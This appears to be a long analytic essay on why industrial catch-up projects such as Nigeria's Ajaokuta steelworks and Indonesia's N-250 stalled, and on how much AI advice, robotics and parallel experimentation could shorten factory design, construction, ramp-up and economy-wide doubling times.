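The error can also go the other way. A government may stop a project because it is going well, for instance when an ally fears the result. The ten later nuclear weapons projects that Hymans listed lasted 159 years in total, or 53 years per success, since three succeeded. But war or foreign pressure helped end some of the unsuccessful projects, so the 53-year figure does not predict how long the next country would take.

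### Four projects that stalled

The reasons for giving up therefore matter as much as the dates. Four well-known cases show how hard those reasons can be to establish.

| Project | Start | Furthest point reached | End or stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajaokuta steelworks, Nigeria | Contract in 1976 or 1979 | Most equipment installed | Work largely stopped in 1983 |
| N-250 airliner, Indonesia | 1989 | Prototype flew in 1995 | State funding ended in 1998 |
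| Protected computer industry, Brazil | 1977 | Regular sales, 3 to 5 years behind world standards | Government began ending protection in 1990 |
| Y-10 airliner, China | 1970 | Prototype flew in 1980 | Cancelled in 1983 or 1985 |

Ajaokuta was to produce 1.3 million tons of steel a year, somewhat more than POSCO's first stage, and an experienced Soviet contractor was to build it. Western firms had already advised Nigeria that a steelworks using local materials would not be profitable. The local ore contained less than 40 percent iron, and the local coal was poorly suited to making coke. The plant would need a 66-kilometre railway for ore and a river port for imported coal. The government also rejected a town closer to the deposits because it was in a region that had recently fought a civil war against the government.

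Nigeria was meanwhile paying for a second large steelworks and three rolling mills. During a recession in 1983 it stopped paying its contractors, and they withdrew their staff. The military took power at the end of that year, and within days the plant's general manager was in jail on corruption charges. A later government handed the plant to an Indian company in 2004, and the next government cancelled the deal in 2008.

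The main cause was plainly institutional, though the cost figures vary widely. The historian Maxim Matusevich told BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, that the initial contract of June 1976 was for $1 billion and that the cost had reached $12.7 billion by February 1980. Other accounts date the construction contract to 1979 and put its price at $2 billion. Estimates of Nigeria's actual spending run from about $6 billion to more than $8 billion. *Nigeria hasn't been able to produce steel*, published in The Conversation, gives the higher figure and blames the missing railway and repeated changes of management.

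The government claimed that the works was 84 percent complete by 1983, and The Conversation puts it at 98 percent. In 2019 the plant's administrator said it was 95.6 percent complete, measured by weight of installed material. He estimated that the rest would cost $1.45 billion and take two years, with more than half going to the railway and port.

Indonesia's aircraft maker, IPTN, also ran out of money, but its failure is harder to classify. The company opened in 1976 under B. J. Habibie, an engineer who had worked in the German aircraft industry. It first assembled foreign designs, then developed a 45-seat plane, the CN-235, with the Spanish firm CASA. Each partner made half of the parts and assembled complete planes. In 1986 American regulators certified the planes that CASA assembled but not the Indonesian ones, which got a British certificate only in 1995, according to Vértesy. Part of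 the delay was institutional, because the Americans wanted Indonesia to set up an independent aviation authority first.

IPTN designed its next plane, the N-250, almost alone. The budget doubled to $1.2 billion. Then the International Monetary Fund required Indonesia to end state support as a condition of its rescue loan. Habibie's son Ilham, the company's vice-president, told Paul Lewis of Flight International that the loss of funding had pushed certification back from March 1999 to late 2000 at the earliest.

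Vértesy also blames technical trouble, including the plane's electronic flight controls. The two prototypes flew about 850 hours, half of what certification required. If they flew most of those hours in the two and a half years between the first flight and the end of funding, testing at the same pace would have lasted until the middle of 2000. The March 1999 target therefore looks unrealistic even with full funding, unless the unfinished third prototype would have made testing much faster. Certification would not have guaranteed customers, because airlines were turning to small jets and few foreign buyers had ordered the N-250.

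The cost of the Indonesian programme is uncertain too. Vértesy writes that investment in IPTN came to $6.5 billion by 1989, but the annual figures in his table add up to about $1.1 billion, with two years missing. Aboulafia (2007), in *September 2007 Letter*, an aerospace analyst's newsletter, puts IPTN's spending at over $2 billion, which would fit the table's total plus the cost of the N-250.

Brazilian firms did learn to make small computers. From 1977 the government kept foreign companies out of that market, and local firms sold copies of American machines. Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, used newspaper price lists for 513 models to compare these computers with American ones of the same specification. The Brazilian machines cost 70 to 100 percent more. Their value for money improved quickly, often about as fast as elsewhere,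 so the industry stayed three to five years behind.

Most of the reasons Luzio and Greenstein report are institutional. Manufacturers had to use Brazilian components, some of which cost two to five times the world price, and regulation limited competition. The component makers may have lacked know-how themselves. After a new president promised in 1990 to end the protection, computer prices began falling faster, by 15 percent a quarter instead of about 5, which suggests the firms had been capable of more. Some of that fall came from firms closing their least efficient lines, and movements in the official exchange rate make the two rates harder to compare.

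Brazilian buyers paid for this policy through higher prices. Luzio and Greenstein (1995) estimated their loss at nearly 20 percent of spending on domestic machines, down from about 33 percent in the working paper. Jeff Seward, who wrote a political history of the policy, attributes its collapse to the industry's weak technology and to the way Brazil became a democracy and opened its economy.

Accounts disagree most about why the Y-10 failed. The plane resembled the Boeing 707, and its test flights went well. Shine's *China aviation history* blames problems that China could not solve without foreign expertise, which would make the cause cognitive. China Focus' *Evolution, Progress & Status of Commercial Aviation Manufacturing Industry in China* blames disadvantages in design and cost compared with Western planes. Vértesy adds that the Chinese aviation authority preferred to import newer aircraft,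 that the project's political backers had fallen from power, and that the United States may have applied pressure.

These explanations are compatible. Boeing stopped making the 707 in 1979 because it burned too much fuel, so the design was out of date by the time China had learned to build a plane like it. The Y-10 could have lost its customers, and then its political support, because the learning was slow.

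The obstacle that stops a project may also be only the first of several. Lenders and ministers can stop a steelworks at any time, while trouble with running it appears only after it opens. Nobody knows how long Nigerian crews would have needed to bring Ajaokuta to full output. Nigeria's other large steelworks, Delta Steel, opened in 1982 with a capacity of a million tons a year. It never made more than 200,000 tons in a year and closed in 1995. Corruption explains some of that, but Ajaokuta might well have taken a long time to reach full output.

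### Convenient dates and memorable cases

Three of these four failures would count as successes if the finishing line were set earlier. The N-250 flew six years after its launch, the Y-10 flew after ten, and Brazilian firms sold working computers throughout the 1980s. Only Ajaokuta would still count as a failure, although its Indian operator reportedly produced some steel there in late 2004.

Successful projects can look much faster for the same reason. China's J-7 fighter, based on the Soviet MiG-21, first flew in 1966, but series production did not begin until 1980. The J-8 first flew in 1969 and entered series production in 1979. Measuring only to the first flight leaves out 14 years for the J-7 and ten for the J-8, although the Cultural Revolution accounts for some of that time.

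A late starting date has a similar effect. In their first decades, Embraer, founded in 1969, sold about three times as much as IPTN. But Brazil was training aeronautical engineers to a high level before Embraer existed, while only a handful graduated in Indonesia during the 1960s. Measuring both firms from their founding counts the benefit of that earlier teaching as Embraer's own achievement.

Writers on tacit knowledge have a reason to prefer slow cases, because years of failed copying make a better story than a machine that engineers build from its drawings at the first attempt, which leaves little to explain. When Soviet advisers left China's aircraft factories in 1960, they took most of the blueprints. According to Vértesy, the factories needed almost five years to resume production of MiG fighters, but only two for the simpler Y-5 transport. An author who wants to show how much know-how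 matters will naturally use the MiG as the example.

The wasted steel at Tangshan is similarly memorable, but Soviet training raised output at the Chinese steel plants by less than a tenth on average in the first two years.

### What studies of industrial policy measure

Studies of whole industries avoid some of this selection, because industry totals include the plants that did badly. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) examines South Korea's drive to build up heavy and chemical industries between 1973 and 1979. The government chose six sectors, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, and directed cheap loans to them. Lane compared their growth before and after the drive began with that of industries the government had not chosen.

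Output in the chosen industries rose by 128 percent relative to the others, and output per worker by 17 percent. Their export advantage developed slowly and became clear only after the drive had ended. The government wanted heavy and chemical products to make up half of all exports by 1980, and they passed that mark by 1983, so the plan took about ten years instead of about seven.

Growth figures like these don't show how long individual projects took. A sector could double its output through one plant that opened quickly or several that opened late. The starting date is also a problem, because POSCO's first stage opened in July 1973, six months after the government announced the drive, which is too soon for the drive to have caused it. Lane checked that the chosen industries had not been growing unusually fast before 1973, but a comparison of past output would miss a mill that was still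 under construction.

The study also can't correct for the choice of South Korea, which economists study partly because it grew so fast. Lane compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad, which helps to rule out a worldwide boom in steel or ships, but that comparison doesn't show how often a similar drive would succeed elsewhere.

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) review the wider research in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*. Governments choose industries for economic and political reasons that researchers can only partly observe, so researchers can't use a simple correlation between support and growth to tell good policy from favours to friends. Recent researchers have tested more narrowly whether a policy moved activity in the intended direction, and they usually find that it did. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik warn against applying East Asian results to other countries without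 considering how their institutions differ. They mainly measure success by outcomes such as investment, exports and productivity, which don't show how long catching up typically takes.

The same review argues that a government needs to be able to drop losers more than it needs to be able to pick winners. The United States guaranteed loans to both the solar firm Solyndra, which failed, and the carmaker Tesla. Four successful ventures by Fundación Chile, including salmon farming, are said to have paid for all its others.

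A government's willingness to close failing projects also affects the corrected estimate. Closing the seven invented steelworks sooner lowered the corrected average without adding any successes. A corrected estimate can therefore be long partly because a government was reluctant to close projects, not only because the work was difficult. Ajaokuta still employed about 3,000 people in 2019 to keep the idle plant from deteriorating.

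### Adding the failures to the division

Whether the failed projects raise the cognitive or the institutional share depends on how they spent their extra years. Suppose the three successful steelworks spent an average of two years on learning, three on construction and one on finding money. Suppose the seven abandoned projects did the same and then lost another six years. The table divides the total project-years under two assumptions about how those six years were spent.

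| Projects counted | Cognitive | Physical | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three successes | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| All ten, if the extra years went on waiting for money | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| All ten, if the extra years went on trying to make the plant work | 61% | 29% | 10% |

The physical share falls in both versions because they assume that the failed projects needed no more construction time than the successes. That assumption is often reasonable. Builders usually finish once they have money, drawings and materials, while a dispute over finance or a process that nobody understands can delay a project indefinitely. None of the four real projects ended mainly because construction was slow. Ajaokuta's missing railway was physical work, but governments had not made sure it was finished.

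Ajaokuta and the Brazilian computer industry therefore raise the institutional share. The N-250 and the Y-10 raise it too if funding and politics stopped them, but they raise the cognitive share if their engineers could not have finished a competitive plane anyway.

The published explanations probably lean towards institutional causes. Managers would rather blame a lost loan than their own engineers, as Ilham Habibie's account of the N-250 may illustrate. Projects that run out of money early never reach the stage where a lack of production know-how would show. Famous failures also tend to be large state projects, which depend heavily on politics. Counting private firms that tried to copy a product, made it badly and closed would raise the cognitive share, but these firms leave even fewer records.

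## Which parts AI could shorten

The pump maker could ask an AI for advice while its own staff still cut open the housings, adjusted the furnace and signed the orders. Or it could let the AI send instructions straight to robots, furnaces and measuring instruments. Getting advice takes little more than a screen and a camera, but direct control requires machines that can carry out the instructions, which a new factory may not have yet.

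Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on how AI might speed up physical production, predicts that AI advice to workers will come first because it requires only better thinking. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would tell each of them what to do in real time. Robots would take over more gradually. Most of the evidence so far concerns advice or small robotic tasks, so any estimate for the later, robotic stage is partly guesswork.

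### Understanding the design

An AI can read the manuals, patents and standards for a product in any language. Ishikawa waited a year for someone to translate his book on cotton spinning, and an AI would now do it in minutes. Given measurements of a sample pump, an AI could also work out how the parts fit together, suggest materials and tolerances, and simulate how metal flows into the mould.

AI can already do expert work in fields where a computer can check the result. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the research organization METR and found that the skills that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

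Work without a clear test of success is harder for AI. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations cover narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check. In two case studies, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) handled the engineering but wrote papers that human researchers firmly rejected. The agents were poor judges of what was worth publishing and had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working.

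A latecomer's problem is probably easier than open-ended research, because its engineers can test their copy against the original product. If a copied pump lifts less water than the original, they know they have more to do. An AI that is good at tasks with a clear test should therefore be more useful for copying than for invention.

The imitation surveys allow a rough estimate of the possible saving. Suppose copying a product takes two years, and thinking takes 19 to 43 percent of that time. If thinking becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, the project will take 15 to 20 months, which is a useful gain but far less than a tenfold one.

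Some of the missing information is not in any document. No AI can determine the pump shaft's tolerances from a single sample. Somebody has to make shafts of different sizes and run them until they wear out. A good simulation could reduce the number of shafts needed, but only with accurate data on the metal and the bearing.

### Running the plant

During a ramp, an AI could suggest which fault to look for, choose the next experiment and interpret the result. Better experiments mean fewer production runs, so the AI could save more than the time engineers spend thinking.

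The best direct comparison of people and algorithms at this work comes from the chip industry. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) had engineers and algorithms compete to find machine settings that met a target in a computer simulation of one manufacturing step. Each experiment cost money. The engineers did better at the start, when they had little data and needed a general sense of how the process behaved. The algorithms were much cheaper near the end, when only fine adjustment remained. Letting an expert begin and an algorithm finish cost half as much as leaving everything to the expert.

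These algorithms had almost no information about chipmaking beyond the results of their own experiments. A current AI model has been trained on a good deal of text about it, so it might also be able to do the expert's part. But a real plant has drifting machines and dirty wafers, and each result can take weeks, a wait the competitors in the simulation did not face.

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described one in California where robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. When a recipe failed, the software proposed another. The team reported that in 17 days the laboratory made roughly two-thirds of the compounds it attempted.

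Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this success in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, arguing that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. A factory could have the same trouble if its AI mistook a cavity in a pump housing for a harmless mark, since running more experiments would then only produce defective housings faster.

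#### Trials with inexperienced people

A latecomer's staff often have little experience, so it matters whether an AI can guide beginners through hands-on work. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with eight of the company's researchers, none a robotics expert. It randomly divided them into two teams of four and asked each team to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude.

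The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and getting data from its sensors. The other team believed incorrect advice online, rejected the easiest way to connect, and still had no connection by lunch. The organizers eventually gave them a hint, and the gap may have been larger without it.

Claude did not help with everything. The team without it was quicker to write a program for steering the robot, although the Claude team's program was easier to use. The Claude team also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. They once told their robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away.

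The sample was tiny. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would have slowed people who had never used it.

In a follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a newer model operated the robot without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the commands. The table shows the time for the four tasks that both human teams completed in 2025.

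| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with a person approving commands | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

In ten months, the time fell from three hours with AI advice to under ten minutes with an AI in control. But the tasks in the table consist mostly of writing software and working out how to communicate with hardware. Claude still could not return the ball to the starting point, which people using a hand controller had managed with some practice. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it in the right direction, but it did not correct the robot's movements precisely enough when the ball rolled off course.

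Neither the human teams nor Claude got a robot to fetch the ball by itself, so the experiment is a censored case if that is the definition of success. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and additional software.

A larger trial in biology gave a less encouraging result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes 153 novices who attempted a series of laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the whole series, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

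The two trials used models of about the same age. Their results probably differed in part because a programmer sees an error message within seconds and can paste it into a chat window. A novice who damages living cells may not find out for days, and may not know which hand movement caused the damage. A factory ramp-up partly resembles both kinds of work. An AI could read a machine's error log as easily as code, but a worker's grip on a casting ladle is harder to put into words.

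An AI could also replace some of the advice that latecomers used to get from visiting experts. If it had read about the two-minute test for molten metal, it could have recommended the test to the Chinese steel plants on the first day. But the Soviet advisers also showed people how to do the test, and that would still require a video, a robot or a colleague.

Halving a two-year ramp looks achievable on this evidence, though nobody has demonstrated it in a new factory. In the 13-round example, if analysis took no time and better choices cut the number of rounds to eight, the ramp would take eight six-week waits, or 48 weeks, instead of 104. Avoiding five of the 13 rounds would be a smaller improvement than the one in the chip simulation, if the simulation's cost savings came mainly from running fewer experiments.

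### Building and equipping the plant

Builders lose time when a drawing or a part is late, and an AI could prevent much of this by keeping the schedule up to date. It could notice in March that a pump due in June will hold up the pipe-fitters in July, and find them other work. The oil and gas projects that Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida studied suggest there is plenty of this wasted time to remove.

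Faster design also helps the builders. If an AI finished the process design before construction began, the firm could order machines with long lead times immediately, and the finished hall would not stand empty until they arrived.

Prefabrication works in a similar way. Suppose builders need ten months to put up a hall and then eight to fit its pipes. If a workshop assembles the pipes into large sections while the hall is going up, and connecting the sections takes three months, the job takes 13 months instead of 18. The drawings have to be right before the workshop starts, because a section 20 centimetres too long won't fit. An AI that checks every drawing against all the others would reduce this risk.

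Forethought estimates that AI advice could make the average manual worker about twice as productive, without robots, by bringing everyone closer to the level of the best. It also estimates that the best workers within a single firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The doubling may be too optimistic for building work, because the best bricklayer may owe some of the difference to strength and years of practice, which advice doesn't supply.

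Doubling productivity would cut construction time by less than half. If 24 of a project's 36 months depend on how fast people work and the other 12 depend on deliveries, the project would still take 24 months.

Robots could also work at night, which would help most in places such as the United States, where builders usually work only by day. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The company says the model improves dexterity, reliability and safety in real environments. To judge its use in construction, a builder would want to know how long a robot takes to fit a pipe in a half-finished hall and how often the joint leaks.

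A large chip plant can have about 100,000 pipe and cable connections. A robot that gets 99 percent of them right leaves 1,000 faults to find, and one that gets 99.9 percent right leaves 100. Claude's trouble with a rolling beach ball suggests that general-purpose models were not yet that reliable in mid-2026, although a machine designed for one kind of joint could do much better.

Concrete also takes time to harden, and machine makers have other orders to fill. The supply of robots is limited too, partly by the precision gears that Denain and Rivière identified. Forethought expects that cutting factory construction from the usual one or two years to a few weeks would be very expensive and would probably require new technology.

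One year is a reasonable target for building a simple plant, since human builders already finish Chinese car factories in 10 to 12 months. Building a chip plant that fast would be remarkable, since even the Japanese average was 19 months.

### Finance, permits and politics

Bad management is the institutional problem that AI advice could most obviously reduce. An AI could give every textile plant in India the kind of advice that consultants gave 14 of them, for much less than consultants charge. Forethought suggests that better organization could make firms about three times as productive, because top firms are about that much more productive than the average firm.

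The 17 percent gain in the textile trial is better evidence of what advice alone can do. Top firms also tend to have newer machines, richer customers and better locations, which a weaker firm would not get by copying their management. An AI might give better advice than the consultants did, but the owners would still have to act on it.

An AI could also help a latecomer raise money by finding faults in its plans before the lenders do. Japanese advisers found more than 100 problems in the first design for POSCO's steelworks. If the Koreans had found them in 1967, they might have taken a better plan to the World Bank and got a different answer in 1969. But Japan's decision to lend also depended on its negotiations with the United States over Okinawa, which a better plan would not have changed.

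Permit applications contain a lot of writing and calculation that AI could do quickly. Some other steps have to wait for the right time of year, such as a survey of nesting birds. An office that receives ten times as many applications may get slower unless its staff use AI too.

Other delays exist because people have a right to refuse. At Pohang, a fairer offer to the residents might have settled the dispute, but the government used force. A more accurate valuation of their homes would not have settled it, since officials could easily have found out the market price. An AI could help a government make a fairer offer or use force.

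Law and ownership could also limit how much time AI saves. A firm may want an AI that has learned to run a rival's plant, but the rival will probably regard that skill as its property. Someone also has to be responsible if a boiler explodes, so a government may insist that a qualified person approve the AI's decisions. If that person takes a day to check a decision the AI made in a minute, the decision still takes about a day.

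A country trying to evade an embargo could use AI to search for second-hand machines and unlisted suppliers, and the country enforcing the embargo could use it to trace them. The supplier of the AI could also cut off access, much as the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China in 1960. A latecomer with its own copy of a good model would be safer from a cutoff, but it could still lack mirrors or machine tools.

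### AI companies as a test

AI companies offer a good test of whether speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole. They have the best models and staff who know how to use them, and they do most of their work on computers. If AI can't shorten their projects much, it would probably shorten a steelmaker's even less.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often its coding agents finished research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose quickly between March and October but depended on the length and type of task.

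| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% |

Suppose a project consists of many tasks of equal length, each taking two to four hours, done one after another. If agents complete 46 percent of them instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 54 percent as long, which makes it about 1.9 times as fast. If half the project's original time was spent waiting for a training run, the project takes 77 percent as long and is 1.3 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain further.

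The agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs, but a run takes the same time whoever monitors it. Good monitoring can still save days by catching a failure early, just as a quick test at a steel plant saves the batch without making the furnace hotter.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, similarly found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research end to end, though it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. By then AI was writing more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had risen from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

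Apparently, either writing code was not limiting the lab's progress, or the engineers now spent much of the saved time guiding the AI. Both explanations fit the critical-path rule. Someone who saw only the share of code written by AI would have expected a much bigger effect on the lab's overall progress.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more positive in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

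His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. The agents may have improved in the meantime, as OpenAI's did between March and October. He may also have meant that AI contributes to a large share of the work, which can be true even if the work would have taken about as long without it. Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster research, because a company can develop four models over a longer period and release them close together. Google also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and more computing power would improve its models even if AI wrote no code.

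Better measurements could partly settle which delays AI can shorten. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark scores may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. It proposes that companies track other figures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. A factory could similarly record how many production runs each new process needed, with and without AI.

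The test is somewhat unfair to the steelmaker, because AI companies are trying to do things nobody has done before, while a latecomer can compare its results with an existing product. But AI companies can also raise money easily and repeat most of their experiments without physical production. On balance, a latecomer in heavy industry would probably gain less from the same AI.

### What happens to the eight-year plant

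The table applies such gains to the invented eight-year plant. It adds one improvement at a time and keeps the earlier ones.

| Improvement | Finance or design, whichever is longer | Construction | Ramp | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Understanding becomes ten times faster | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| The ramp takes half as long | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Construction takes one year | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
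| Finance takes one year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

As before, a faster design study saves no time while the founders are still looking for money. After the next two improvements, finance accounts for three of the remaining five years. Once finance takes only one year, the faster design study shortens the total from four years to three.

Even the last row is only 2.7 times as fast as the original, although the design study is ten times as fast.

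Some of these improvements are more likely than others. AI that only gives advice could plausibly deliver the faster design study and the shorter ramp. It might also help builders match the 20 months it took to build the large Taiwanese chip plant. If all three happened and finance still took three years, the total would be five years and eight months. Building in one year would probably require robots or a simpler plant, and raising the money in one year would require willing lenders.

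### Ways around the slow steps

All these estimates assume that the AI follows a human team's plan but does some steps faster. A much more capable AI might choose another plan. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after they take over research. If she is right, copying a chip plant should take them little time.

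Epoch AI replies that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but much less about how hard particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do and what machines it controls, and then estimating how long the technology would take to build. It also mentions Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Tsiolkovsky's theory was correct, but building the rocket also required pumps, alloys and government funding.

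A different design can save a lot of time, though. SMIC avoided waiting for an EUV machine by using multipatterning, and carmakers can convert an old plant much faster than they can build a new one. A clever AI might find many such substitutions that human engineers have missed.

For the invented plant, the best choice might be a much smaller factory in a rented building. It would need less money and less construction, which could shorten both of the slowest stages. The firm would then make its first sale years earlier, but it would have to expand later to reach the output it originally wanted. A fair comparison would include the time that expansion took.

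AI can also copy its skills directly, which people can't do. The chipmaker Multiplex spent months training engineers before it moved a process between its own plants. An AI that had learned the process could run at ten plants the next day, with a record of every failed experiment. This would make tacit knowledge much easier to pass on, at least for the skills the AI uses.

The first plant would still have to ramp up. Since some know-how applies only to particular equipment, a copied AI would also need to adjust wherever the machines differ. A latecomer with only one plant gets nothing from copying unless another firm shares what its AI has learned. Established producers, whose experience is the most useful, have the least reason to share it.

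Parallel attempts are probably the strongest reason to expect a much faster ramp. Forethought points out that a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one. Suppose a plant has five faults, each hidden until the engineers fix the one before, and any proposed remedy has a 20 percent chance of working. Trying one remedy per round takes 25 rounds on average. If the AI tries ten different remedies in each round, the chance that at least one works is

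1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89,

so the plant needs between five and six rounds. At six weeks a round, the ramp falls from almost three years to about eight months.

A chip plant can run some trials in parallel cheaply by giving different settings to different wafers in the same batch, but a steelworks with one blast furnace can't. If a plant has room for only ten trials, ten million copies of an AI couldn't run more of them than ten copies could, though they might choose better ones.

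Even with unlimited trials, the plant would need at least five rounds, because each fault hides the next. If a bearing overheats only after a week, testing more pumps side by side won't reveal the problem within an hour, but running one pump faster and under a heavier load might.

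## How fast an automated economy could build factories

The hypothetical eight-year plant makes goods for ordinary customers. If factories could supply each other with machines and the robots to run them, the time they would collectively take to double in number would matter more. This growth compounds, so small differences in the doubling time have large effects. An economy that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, while one that doubles every two and a half years is only four times as large.

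Published forecasts differ enormously, largely because their authors disagree about which of the old delays would remain.

### Ten times the output from human workers

For the period when AI directs human workers, Forethought multiplies its factor of two for better-advised workers by its factor of three for better-run firms, and by another two for office workers who move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Forethought rounds the result, 12, to about ten and thinks the increase could come within a few years.

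The first two factors probably overlap, since the best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers. The third holds only if twice as many people can make twice as much with existing machines. Some of the extra people could work nights, but a blast furnace already runs day and night, and ten times as many cars would need about ten times as much steel. A tenfold gain would require many new mines, power stations and steelworks, so the time it takes to build them matters even in this first stage.

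### How soon robots could double

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, but machines were no better than today's.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would double their stock in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to make this two to four times faster, which would cut the time to a year or less.

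The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three shifts and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and it costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which normally pays for itself over ten years. If robot production has to double in one year, the new factories have to pay for themselves much sooner. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

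Both methods give estimates of about a year, but neither is precise. The first leaves out the power stations that factories rely on, which need a lot of equipment relative to their output. In an appendix, Forethought settles on "a few years" for the first real doublings, although its main text suggests about one year.

Forethought also expects robots to become easier to make with practice. By its estimate, their number would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in number, and the first three took a year each, robots would be doubling every three months after four and a half years. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI agrees that fruit flies prove physical things can double that fast, but considers them weak evidence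 about AI.

### What input-output tables can tell us

A more careful estimate counts the mines, power stations and everything else that factories need. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made one with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percent (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*).

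An economy of 100 identical machines, each able to do any job without human help, shows how such a table gives a growth rate. In a year, a machine can either make 10 tons of steel or build two new machines, each of which takes 7.5 tons of steel. If 60 machines make steel and 40 build machines, the economy makes 600 tons of steel and uses all of it to build 80 new machines. Ten old machines wear out, so the economy grows by 70 machines, or 70%, in a year. This split gives the fastest growth, because more builders would run out of steel and more steelmakers would make more than the builders could use.

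New machines start work as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds at a rate g of 0.7 per year:

doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.69 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year.

Binder did the same calculation with American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and with records of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He also assumed that robots and computers replace all workers and that everything else stays as it was in 2017. He found that physical output could double roughly every year with the fastest-growing mix of industries.

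At the prices Binder expects, paying for robots and chips slows growth only a little, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor day and night pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants ran only their present hours, the economy would double in just over two years.

The real economy grows slowly because it lacks workers for more machines, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Suppose 80 of an economy's 100 machines make consumer goods, 12 make steel and 8 build machines. Those 8 build 16 machines a year, of which 10 replace old ones, so the economy grows by 6 percent a year.

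### Starting from today's economy

An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services can't immediately start doubling every year, because it has too few of the machines that make machines. Suppose consumption in the 100-machine economy stays the same and every additional machine makes steel or machines. The number of machines then reaches 200 after 3.6 years and 400 only a year and a half later.

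Binder found a similar pattern when he modelled the change industry by industry. Output of machinery and metals can double within months because the United States now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. He treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

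The table gives his main results. Except where noted, plants run almost round the clock, as they would in a national emergency.

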